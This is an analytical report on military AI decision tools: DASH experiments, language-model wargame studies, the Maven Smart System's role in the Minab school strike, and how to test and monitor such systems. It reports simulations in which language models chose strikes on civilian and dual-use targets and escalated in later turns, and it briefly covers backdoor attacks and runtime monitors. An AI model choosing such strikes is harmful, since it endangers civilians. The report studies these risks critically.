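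The 400-fold figure covers only the time taken to produce options. Suppose a tool writes ten options in eight seconds and an officer spends one minute checking each. The job then takes about ten minutes instead of 16. If the officer checks only the top three, it takes about three minutes, which is about five times faster. The results that seem to include people's work show gains of similar size: sevenfold in DASH-1, and five or six tasks in the time of one at MASH. These gains are large, but both figures are early and come from the organisation that ran the experiments.

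Too many options can also burden a staff. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem, and if 70% are valid, 90 of those 300 won't work. No staff could read them all, so the tools ranked them by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Battle managers therefore most need to know how often the top few options are workable, but the Air Force hasn't released that figure.

Errors can also accumulate when tools are linked, as they were in MASH. If three tools are each right 90% of the time, their errors are independent and nobody corrects the output between steps, all three will be right only 73% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, all three will be right only 34% of the time. Staff can avoid much of this loss by checking the first tool's output before passing it on, but this uses up some of the time saved.

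### When the staff can't check the plan

The DASH tools may be most useful where their users are least able to check them. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a particular surveillance plane, although a satellite might do the job without risking a crew. He valued software that suggests options he wouldn't have considered. But he also said he lacks the training to make full use of the other services' systems, so he would presumably struggle to notice if the software chose the wrong satellite.

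Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, prefers to begin with narrow uses. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argues that operators can then still sense what a result should look like and question one that seems wrong. This is sensible, but it gives up some of the unusual options that Mucheberger liked. An alternative is to keep those options and send each to somebody who knows the weapon, which takes more people and time.

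Mistakes in a fluent plan are hard to see even for people who know the subject. Breaking Defense describes the DASH-2 errors as subtle and notes that such errors take more expertise to correct. Many of the tools gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop found that this made battle managers more confident. But a written reason is more output from the same software, not an independent check. In the Brazilian test, Llama's score fell from 7 to 5 when it had to justify its answers. Dantas and colleagues think that an early slip in the justification led the model to a wrong choice that fitted what it had already written. (They also changed a setting that controls randomness, and two questions is a small difference.)

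Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH-3 as a sceptic and came to trust the tools. She told Henley that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. Using them as a foundation is reasonable as long as somebody can tell which 20% is missing. The aircraft-identification experiments found that people rely more on a machine's advice when a task is hard, which is also when the missing part is hardest to see.

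A staff could use the time saved by a faster draft to look for what the draft is missing, but the MASH captain described using that time to complete more tasks.

### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers can't check a language model's judgment of an opponent's intentions against known correct answers, so they put models in charge of imaginary countries and record what they do. In a 2024 study, Rivera and colleagues had models run eight nations in a crisis and scored how far the models escalated it. Newer models have replaced those tested, and the study now matters mainly because later researchers have reused its method and code.

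*Red Lines and Grey Zones*, published by Toby Drinkall of the University of Oxford in October 2025, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. These models were newer than those in the first escalation studies but have since been overtaken. Each model played 30 simulations of an air war, ten in each of three regions. In each simulation, copies of one model ran six nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions a turn from a list of 30, which included five strikes on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations. Drinkall gave every civilian and dual-use strike an expected number of civilian casualties, based on three historical attacks of the same kind.

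| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Strikes on civilian targets per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Strikes on dual-use targets per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 5–9 | 22.9 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
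| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes chose actions that the laws of war plainly forbid, but much less often than a random player would. Six nations taking three actions in each of 14 turns make 252 choices. Random choices would hit about 42 civilian targets, while Llama hit between three and four.

A deliberate strike on a refugee camp is also easier for a staff to deal with, because a reviewer can recognise it at once and a simple filter could block it. The dual-use strikes are harder, because whether a bridge is a lawful target depends on who uses it and what its loss would do to civilians. They were also at least five times as common for every model. The three models barely differed on dual-use strikes, so choosing a different one would not have helped much.

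Drinkall cautions that half of the actions on the list were strikes, which may have pushed the models towards violence. No human players faced the same choices, and people might behave badly in such a game too. Drinkall cites Emery's hypothesis that abstract, computer-run wargames encourage escalation because they hide the death and suffering from the players.

The simulations are also a limited test of how well a model understands an opponent, because every nation in a simulation ran on the same model. A real enemy has different habits and may try to mislead. The scores measure what a model chose to do, not whether it understood why its opponents acted as they did.

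Park and colleagues describe more recent simulations in which versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini played opposing national leaders, and others in which such models compared ways to attack and respond in a conflict between Iran and Israel. They take these as evidence that current models can reason strategically and weigh the risk of escalation. That probably describes what the models can produce. But a model can write a convincing account of an adversary's thinking that is wrong, and staff can check very little of such an account.

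### Long exercises and long conversations

In Drinkall's simulations, expected casualties per civilian or dual-use strike rose across all three models from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and strikes on civilian targets became more frequent. The models may have drifted away from their early restraint, or they may have been responding to a worsening war. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by describing the situation at turn 12 to a fresh copy of the model. If the fresh copy chose milder strikes, the long exchange would be the likelier cause.

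Drinkall also cites work from 2024 in which models that did well on single questions often became inconsistent in longer exchanges, and small early errors spread through later answers. His own set-up could have introduced such errors, because a separate program summarised each turn for the players, and anything it left out of turn three would have been missing from turn four.

Dantas and colleagues limited their assistant to five passages per answer, partly because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. But the assistant also keeps up to 100 earlier turns of the conversation in the prompt, which could make it long again. It also turns users' complaints into standing rules. When one reviewer asked for numbered lists, the assistant began using them within two turns. If an analyst entered a mistaken correction about a radar, that could persist too.

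Starting a new conversation clears errors like these, much as restarting a Patriot computer reset its clock. The staff must then re-enter all the information the model needs, and may leave something out. The DASH simulations lasted about an hour or less, so they offer little evidence about how a model performs after three weeks on the same operation.

### From Las Vegas to a working headquarters

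The U.S. Space Force release *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes the MASH software as "directly translatable" to the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. That may be true of the code, but the performance figures are much less likely to transfer unchanged.

The experiments used unclassified stand-ins for the real command networks, where certifying new software can take months. Ohlund said after DASH-3 that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can execute. Data will also be a problem. During DASH-2 some tools gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, and companies struggled to combine information from different sources. A vendor can tidy 20 pages before an experiment, but at a working headquarters new reports arrive all day in formats that Cropsey says are often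 incompatible.

Results should carry over to war best when the task is to check definite constraints. A tool that correctly calculates whether a bomber can reach a target and return can do the same in a war, provided the fuel figures are right. Tasks that require judgement should carry over worst, because the results depend on how the enemy behaves and what the commander is willing to risk.

The newest experiments are starting to test judgement. Henley reports in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* that the rules of engagement changed during play in the July 2026 DASH scenarios, and that Ohlund wants future scenarios to pose problems for which "there is no perfect answer". Researchers also studied operators' workload at the event, and the laboratory's lead scientist concluded that a well-designed tool can free up people's attention.

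That is closer to what commanders face, but a score like 97% becomes harder to interpret because it depends more on who marks the plans. If two experienced officers disagree about one plan in five, a tool that scores 97% with one could score as low as 77% with the other.

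## The Maven Smart System and the strike on the Minab school

The Maven Smart System does some of the same work as the DASH tools, but it was already in service. US Central Command (Centcom) used it to help plan the opening attacks of the war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That morning, two Tomahawk missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Iran had separated the school from a naval base about nine years earlier, but a US database still listed the building as part of the base.

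### What the platform does

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the Maven Smart System is one product of Project Maven and the image-recognition models are another. Palantir built the system, which displays the models' detections on a single map along with radar tracks, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. In 2024 Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources.

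When a model detects a possible target in live video, a yellow box appears around it. The user selects the box, and the software lists nearby aircraft or missile batteries that could attack, with the distance, fuel and time each would need. It can also recommend and rank these options. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

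Users can ask language models questions in ordinary English and use them to summarize long documents or look for patterns across thousands of detections. The model used so far has been Anthropic's Claude.

Intelligence staff have usually recorded fixed targets, such as bases and bridges, in a database years earlier, so no detector has to find them. The platform helps staff sort these records, decide which targets to hit first and match each one to a weapon. It can process an incorrect record just as quickly as a correct one.

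### How fast it works

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a unit that specialises in rapid deployments, developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying them, removing any that were unlawful, prioritising the rest and assigning them to firing units. Each exercise began with simple simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises, so when a change in the weather made an algorithm perform worse, soldiers and developers could soon work together to improve it.

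Probasco also provided the best-known comparison of the platform's efficiency. Katrina Manson gave daily totals in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), and an Army officer told Bloomberg in 2024 how much faster he worked with the software.

| Reported pace | Who supplied the figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 people match a 2003 cell of more than 2,000 | Probasco, after interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors | Staff needed for similar performance |
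| 80 targets an hour instead of 30 | One targeting officer, to Bloomberg | One person's approvals |
| 5,000 targets a day instead of 1,000, once the platform had language models | Manson, in GZERO Media | Targets the system can process |
| More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours | CSIS, on the first day of the Iran war | Strikes |

All four figures measure speed or staffing, and none shows how many of the targets were correct. CSIS says the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but gives no error rate to support this.

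The 2003 cell handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq, and many people consider it the most efficient in US history. A cell that does the same work with a hundredth of the staff has a hundredth of the staff time for each target. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If that was true of the 2003 cell, and the software now does all the collecting, the new cell can spend at most a third as much staff time analysing each target as the old one did. Cukor's percentages were a rough impression, but they suggest that easier data collection cannot account for the whole reduction in staff.

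The officer's figure includes every approval, right or wrong. Manson describes an Army targeter, possibly the same officer, who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

The increase from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day may come from a single source. CSIS attributes the claim of a fivefold gain from language models to an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Manson quotes in her book. The meaning of "process" is also unclear. If it includes a five-minute human check of each target, 5,000 a day would require 18 reviewers on duty day and night. Army leaders hope to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If one person made each decision, each member of a 20-person cell would have 72 seconds per decision.

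CSIS calls the 1,000 strikes on Iran a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform, but does not explain how it calculated the earlier limit. The military had also spent years building its list of Iranian targets, so the figure reflects that work as well as the software's speed.

Performance figures measured with one language model may not hold when another replaces it. In 2026 the Pentagon disagreed with Anthropic over limits on how it could use Claude, and told its vendors to remove the model from their Pentagon products. Anthropic is challenging the decision in court.

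### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's military. According to Just Security, Iran fenced it off from the rest of the compound between 2013 and 2016, removed the watchtowers and opened three public entrances. Satellite images described in Bloomberg's fullest account of the strike, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, suggest that builders had finished by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a public presence online for years.

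In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. An earlier Bloomberg report, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, says that this tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The analyst reportedly told one other person. Staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

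That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. The Government Accountability Office said in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies" and could not meet current needs. Its more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, so MIDB remains the authority on targets. MIDB is also the national database for no-strike lists, which record the places that forces must not attack. An officer who looked up the school there to check whether it was protected would therefore have been relying on the same database that held the wrong information about it.

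Intelligence staff knew old records were a general problem. In the mid-2010s, some of their targeting data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old, and people worked double shifts to update it by hand. In 2017, as relations with North Korea worsened, they began to update several thousand old target records for that country. Updating the critical ones took more than a year, even with satellites taking new pictures for the purpose.

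In late February 2026 the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The Revolutionary Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether the software or a person made that recommendation. In past conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare and assess target lists, but people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work to several minutes.

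According to The New York Times (2026), Centcom officers then set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is responsible for MIDB. The missiles hit soon after 11 a.m. The school had begun sending children home because of the war, but many parents had received the message no more than half an hour before the strike and had not yet arrived.

### Cuts to the civilian-harm team

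After a 2021 drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul, the Biden administration built up Pentagon teams to prevent such mistakes. Their reviews could include mapping the civilians around a target, estimating how many people were there and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack. The reviews were not mandatory but had become routine.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the cuts removed about 90% of the staff across several teams, leaving fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Spending 15 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken one person about 31 eight-hour days and ten people just over three.

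Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the staff cuts and a separate decision to keep the team out of planning and operations, so restoring the nine posts would not have been enough. A review might not have caught the mistake either. A reviewer should have noticed a school when mapping nearby civilians from current images, but could have missed it by relying on MIDB.

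Commanders can also order an optional process called target vetting, in which officials review new images and disagreements about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this process before the opening day of a campaign. Centcom vetted its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this optional process, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

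### The number of dead

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to nearly 200. The best documented is from Airwars (2026), which identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and found reports of at least 95 people wounded.

The prosecutor of Minab County reached almost the same total in April, when he reduced the official count from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Investigators needed DNA tests to identify many of the victims, which may be why the early count was too high.

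Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown* reports that a UN mission counted more than 150 dead at the school and at least 178 civilians killed by US airstrikes. It also attributes 22 deaths to a strike on the town of Lamerd. Subtracting those 22 from the 178 leaves 156, so the mission probably used the prosecutor's total.

Most of the higher death tolls seem to repeat early counts. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* quotes Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers killed, but other reports give 168 as the early total for everyone killed. In May, Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters still quoted Iranian officials' figure of more than 175.

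### Whether people or Maven were to blame

In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, cited former military officials and others who knew about parts of the campaign. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a deliberate target, probably from a list that intelligence staff had built up over decades. They said those staff had missed both the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school.

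According to these sources, reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If anything had seemed wrong, they would normally have asked for image software to compare old and new pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did. Much of this account describes common practice, so it is weaker evidence of what Centcom's staff did that week.

Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have revealed the school. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But software can only use such a listing if somebody gives it access and configures it to search. Maven included a language model that could summarise documents, but no published account reports that anyone used it to check the site.

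In September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg they agreed that the intelligence was outdated, but said some Centcom staff had also relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected the software to flag old information or inconsistencies in the records behind a target, and the officials could not explain why the staff expected this. If this account is right, the staff showed a form of automation bias in which people take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

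Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users of tools like Maven often form their own understanding of what the software does, which can differ from the contract. It may therefore be true both that Palantir is right about what it had agreed to provide and that staff expected more, as the officials said.

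A July CNN report complicates both accounts. According to The New Arab's summary, three sources said that senior officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the Pentagon's target-development platform contained the alerts. The summary does not name the platform. If it was Maven, the software did what some staff expected of it and people overrode the result, but if it was another system, the staff working in Maven may never have seen the warnings. The junior staff who trusted the software and the senior officers who dismissed the alerts may also have been different people.

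The evidence is strongest for a human failure at the start. The building's record was wrong for years, and staff who reviewed the building when they had no war to prepare for did not correct the error, so more time in February 2026 would not have guaranteed a better result. Rushed planning and trust in Maven then removed some of the last chances to notice the error. Public information does not show how much each factor contributed, and officials described many small failures rather than one decisive one.

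Jack Shanahan, who once ran Project Maven, held the command responsible, saying there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for targeting jobs in 2017. Those who had to check the list may therefore have lacked experience as well as time.

Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources. The Washington Post (2026) spoke to more than a dozen and reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Bloomberg drew on officials involved in the investigation and more than two dozen other people. Some sources may have spoken to several outlets, so agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than it looks. The sources also have different interests, since officers who approved the strike have reason to blame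 the software and people close to Palantir have reason to blame the data.

### Why better image recognition would not have saved the school

The missiles appear to have hit what Centcom aimed at. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) found that guided weapons directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. The database listed the building's location correctly but its use incorrectly.

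Image-recognition models make a different kind of mistake, such as labelling a bus as a tank or missing a truck in the snow. No published account attributes the choice of the school to such a model. Even if Maven's reported accuracy on tanks had been 100% instead of 60%, the school would still have been on the list because of the old record. Software that compared current and older images could have helped, but someone would have had to request the comparison and then ask what the new walls and playground meant.

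The relevant part of length of deployment here is the age of the data. Patriot's clock error grew with every hour of running. The Minab record instead became wrong when Iran turned the building into a separate school, and then stayed wrong. What grows with time is the number of records like it in a database that nobody checks. If a fixed share *r* of listed sites changes use each year, and *t* years have passed since the last check, then:

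share of records out of date = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*

If half a percent of sites changed use each year, five records in every 1,000 would be out of date after one year and about 44 after nine years. The rate is invented, and a site that changes use may still be military.

Speed affects how many of those 44 errors lead to strikes, although Maven did not cause them. A force that can hit 100 targets a day needs ten days to work through a list of 1,000. It would attack about four outdated targets on the first day, and discovering one mistake could prompt staff to recheck the remaining 900 records. A force that hits all 1,000 on the first day may discover its first mistake too late to recheck the others. According to Bloomberg, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the US was responsible for the strike on the school. By the end of the day, US forces had hit more than 1,000 targets.

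A lack of time for checking is also hard to excuse, because the Minab site had been on file for years. In the North Korean update, intelligence staff rechecked thousands of records when leaders made it a priority, though it took more than a year. That work has to happen before anyone orders a war, because a review in the last few days could not replace it.

### The UN findings and the unreleased Pentagon report

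In September the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It considered the school "clearly identifiable", classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack, and concluded that US forces' failure to take every practical step to check whether the school was a military target "went beyond negligence". Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) describes this as a finding of recklessness. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. But if CNN's sources are right, the warnings they describe would support the charge of recklessness, because officers who ignored them had been told that the intelligence might be wrong.

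The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and the US has not publicly accepted responsibility. By early March, a preliminary military review had concluded that the US was probably to blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, then ordered a full investigation and appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead it. Lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and that Centcom has held on to it since, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

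In May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was nearly finished but "complex", because the school was on an active cruise-missile base. That description conflicts with the satellite evidence that the school was a separate site with its own entrances. President Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

AP (2026) noted the same month that there was still no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike. Senator Kaine's office (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and why the school had stayed on the list for years. In October, sources told Bloomberg that officials intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon said the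 investigation was still going on.

The Pentagon was not known to have released its report on the Minab strike by early December 2026. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would make the Pentagon give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would have no effect as long as the Pentagon can say the investigation is unfinished. The Senate's draft bill also seeks to force the release of the Minab report and other investigations into civilian harm.

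### Data checks added after the strike

Palantir has since added software to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target for disqualifying facts and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the software had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many, how serious they were or how often it raised false alarms. The addition shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had promised one before the strike.

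In June the Pentagon also introduced a project to use AI agents (programs that carry out several steps on their own) for similar checks. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing target records with public sources such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. This could have flagged the Minab school, which was easy to find online. It would be less useful for a clinic that has never appeared on a public map, and an enemy could try to protect a weapons store by listing it as a school.

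Even a good check will produce many false alarms if most records are correct. Suppose the software examines the 1,000 targets above, finds 40 of the 44 outdated records and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Staff then have about 136 flags to investigate, of which only 40, or 29%, are real problems. At an hour each, this would take five people less than four days. A headquarters preparing a deliberate campaign has time for this, but commanders in a hurry would be tempted to skip it because it would use up much of the time saved by producing the list in minutes.

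According to CNN's sources, officers at Centcom had ignored alerts about old intelligence before the strike. More such alerts would help little if officers could dismiss them just as easily. A safer design would withhold a target until a named person had reviewed recent evidence of who uses the site and recorded the date of that evidence.

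## Testing across operating conditions and setting limits on use

A test plan for a military AI system should measure performance under each set of conditions its users expect, because an average can hide a condition in which the system performs poorly. For example, a detector might succeed 99% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in snow. If one test in ten is in snow, the average is about 95%, but a force fighting in the snow of a northern winter will get 60%.

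### Choosing the conditions

Testers first choose levels for each factor, meaning the particular values they will try. For a detector in a targeting cell, the levels might be:

- **Task:** finding vehicles, telling military vehicles from civilian ones, and spotting decoys
- **Environment:** desert, forest, town and snow
- **Age of the training data:** one month, six months and two years
- **Workload:** 10, 40 and 80 items per reviewer per hour

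Tests should include some levels beyond what planners expect. Patriot's designers expected a battery to run for a few hours at each site, so only a much longer test would have exposed the clock error. Testers can measure the effect of two-year-old data without waiting two years by training a copy of the model on images at least that old and testing it on new ones.

Testers should then give the same items to the model alone, the crew alone and the crew with the model. The Brazilian test of radar questions included only the first two. The model can work through thousands of recorded images overnight, while trials with a crew are slow. The crew trials also need some planted errors, because a model that is right 98% of the time makes only two mistakes per 100 items, which is too few to measure how many a reviewer catches. But too many planted errors would keep the crew unusually alert and make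 its performance look better than it is.

Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, defines reliability as a system's ability to complete a specific mission without failure. It counts problems with data, enemy attacks on the model and poor teamwork between people and machine among the possible causes of failure. By that definition, the system fails a trial if the model finds a tank but the crew wrongly rejects the detection.

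### How many trials 95% takes

If a buyer wants to be 95% confident that a system succeeds at least 95% of the time, the test has to be long enough that a system below that standard would probably fail at least once. A system that is exactly 95% reliable gets through *n* trials without a failure with probability 0.95^*n*:

0.95^58 = 5.1%

0.95^59 = 4.8%

The buyer therefore needs 59 trials without a failure. If one fails, the total rises to 93.

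The levels above make 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations. At 59 trials per combination, that is 6,372 trials. If a trial with a crew took half an hour, one test range working eight hours a day would need about 400 days. This count leaves out two parts of length of deployment, the system's running time and the crew's time on campaign. Adding three levels of each would raise the total to 972 combinations and 57,348 trials.

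A good system would also fail many of these tests. One that is 99% reliable has only a 55% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, so it would fail the test in about 48 of the 108 combinations by chance. A system that was exactly 95% reliable everywhere would still pass in about five. Longer tests that allow a few failures distinguish good systems from bad ones more fairly, but they cost more.

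For some jobs, 95% reliability is a low standard. At 80 nominations an hour, it allows four mistakes every hour. Demonstrating 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes 299 trials without a failure, and demonstrating 99.9% takes 2,995. The detector in the example town needed a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% to reach 95% precision. To confirm that rate with 95% confidence, testers would have to show the detector about 5,990 non-targets without a false alarm.

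All these numbers are valid only if the trials are independent. Fifty-nine frames from one video are closer to one trial than to 59, and 59 trials with the same crew mostly measure how that crew performs.

### Ways to run fewer trials

Workload affects the crew but doesn't change the model's output for a given image. Testers can therefore use recorded images to measure the model alone in 36 combinations of task, environment and data age, and run crew trials on a smaller set.

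A designed experiment is a systematic way to choose that set. The 12 combinations below include every possible pair of levels at least once. For example, one combines snow with decoys, and another combines two-year-old data with 80 items an hour.

| | Finding vehicles | Military or civilian | Spotting decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 1 month, 10 an hour | 6 months, 40 an hour | 2 years, 80 an hour |
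| Forest | 6 months, 80 an hour | 2 years, 10 an hour | 1 month, 40 an hour |
| Town | 2 years, 40 an hour | 1 month, 80 an hour | 6 months, 10 an hour |
| Snow | 1 month, 40 an hour | 6 months, 80 an hour | 2 years, 10 an hour |

Testing 12 combinations 59 times each takes 708 trials, a ninth of the full number. The design assumes that failures come from one factor or from two acting together. It would miss a failure that happens only when snow, two-year-old data and an overloaded crew coincide, because the only test with snow and two-year-old data has a lightly loaded crew. Twelve combinations are also too few to measure the effect of every pair separately, since that would take at least 40. Testers should add combinations wherever they have reason to expect trouble, such as bad weather with a heavy workload.

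Pooling means counting trials from different combinations together. If testers run each of the 12 combinations 20 times, or 240 trials in all, every environment gets 60. If none fails, they can claim at least 95% reliability in each environment, averaged over the other conditions they tried there. The average is useful only if those conditions are similar enough for it to describe all of them. A single successful trial in each of the 108 combinations would support an average reliability of at least 97%, but a combination in which the system fails half the time would have an even chance of passing its only trial.

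Simulation can supply far more trials. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, estimate that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, and argue that modern simulators make this more practical. However, the simulator has to reproduce the conditions that make the system fail. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so more runs would not have shown whether the tools chose the wrong sensor under cloud. Simulation is best used to search for weak spots, which testers can then confirm in live trials. Testers also need some live trials where the simulator predicts success, or they may miss failures it did not predict.

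### Monitoring after fielding

Performance can drift even after a thorough test. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the Air Force, lists some gradual causes, including changes in the landscape, dirt on a sensor and updates to the sensor's software. It also warns that a model trained without data from freezing weather will not be accurate in those conditions. The study predates current systems, but they are still affected by dirt and frost.

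The most direct check is to compare a random sample of outputs with ground truth, meaning independent evidence of what was there. Suppose a system had a 10% error rate in testing. Staff check 100 outputs a week and order a retest if they find 16 or more errors. If the error rate is still 10%, they will order an unnecessary retest in about 4% of weeks, or about twice a year. If it has doubled to 20%, they have an 87% chance of ordering a retest in the first week.

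Checking a sample of the system's detections can't reveal the targets it missed. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, therefore recommend that analysts also spot-check images without any cues from the AI. Developers can add the missed targets and false alarms to the training data.

Ground truth is scarce in war because the enemy hides and deceives, a strike can destroy the evidence, and investigators often can't reach the site. CSET notes that commanders struggle to get accurate data even on their own forces. Staff may learn something about a place they attacked, but they rarely find out whether a nomination they rejected was correct. Some records may also be misleading, as in Gaza if the army really did record people Lavender had marked as terrorists whenever a strike killed them. A unit can create some ground truth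 by parking its own vehicles under its drones. This tests recall in the current weather, although the enemy's vehicles may look different and will probably be better hidden.

Staff can watch for changes in a model's inputs without ground truth. Software can compare new images with the training images for brightness, angle and resolution, and can track how many objects the model flags. A sudden change in any of these measures is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that performance has fallen. The National Academies study describes detecting such shifts as a major challenge, because models cannot reliably recognise unfamiliar data.

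The study therefore suggests separate monitors that check the AI while it runs. They are especially important against backdoor attacks, in which an enemy tampers with the training data so that a chosen signal, perhaps a painted mark, later makes the model fail. Testers can't try every possible signal, but they can make the model fail on purpose and see whether the monitor detects the failure.

A unit should decide in advance what will lead it to retest or withdraw a system, because otherwise a busy commander can explain away poor results week after week. For an image model, the triggers could include a move to a new region, the first snowfall, new sensor software, a new enemy paint scheme or too many errors in the weekly sample.

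In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Some of the 10 projects were at an early stage, which may excuse some of those answers. But monitoring is harder to add later if developers haven't designed the system to keep the necessary records.

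### Deciding when a system is ready

The Pentagon rates new technology on a nine-level readiness scale, from basic principles to proven use in operations. Browne and Bailey argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI. A model can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in one operational environment, then fail when it meets data unlike its training data. They propose five further requirements:

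1. **Alignment:** the system's behaviour stays within the commander's goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
2. **Justified confidence:** test results across many conditions support trust in the system.
3. **Governance:** the organisation has assigned responsibility for the system, keeps track of its versions, monitors it and can shut it down.
4. **Data readiness:** the training and test data suit the mission.
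5. **Human readiness:** operators understand the system's limits and have procedures for using it.

A system has to meet a minimum standard on all five, so excellent test scores can't make up for an untrained crew. It can also lose its ready status later, for instance if retraining changes the model.

Browne and Bailey set no general pass marks. They argue that whether a 5% error rate is acceptable depends partly on whether the AI controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. That distinction is reasonable when people check the recommendations properly. If officers in Gaza did approve names after 20 seconds, an error in a recommendation was nearly as dangerous as an error in a weapon.

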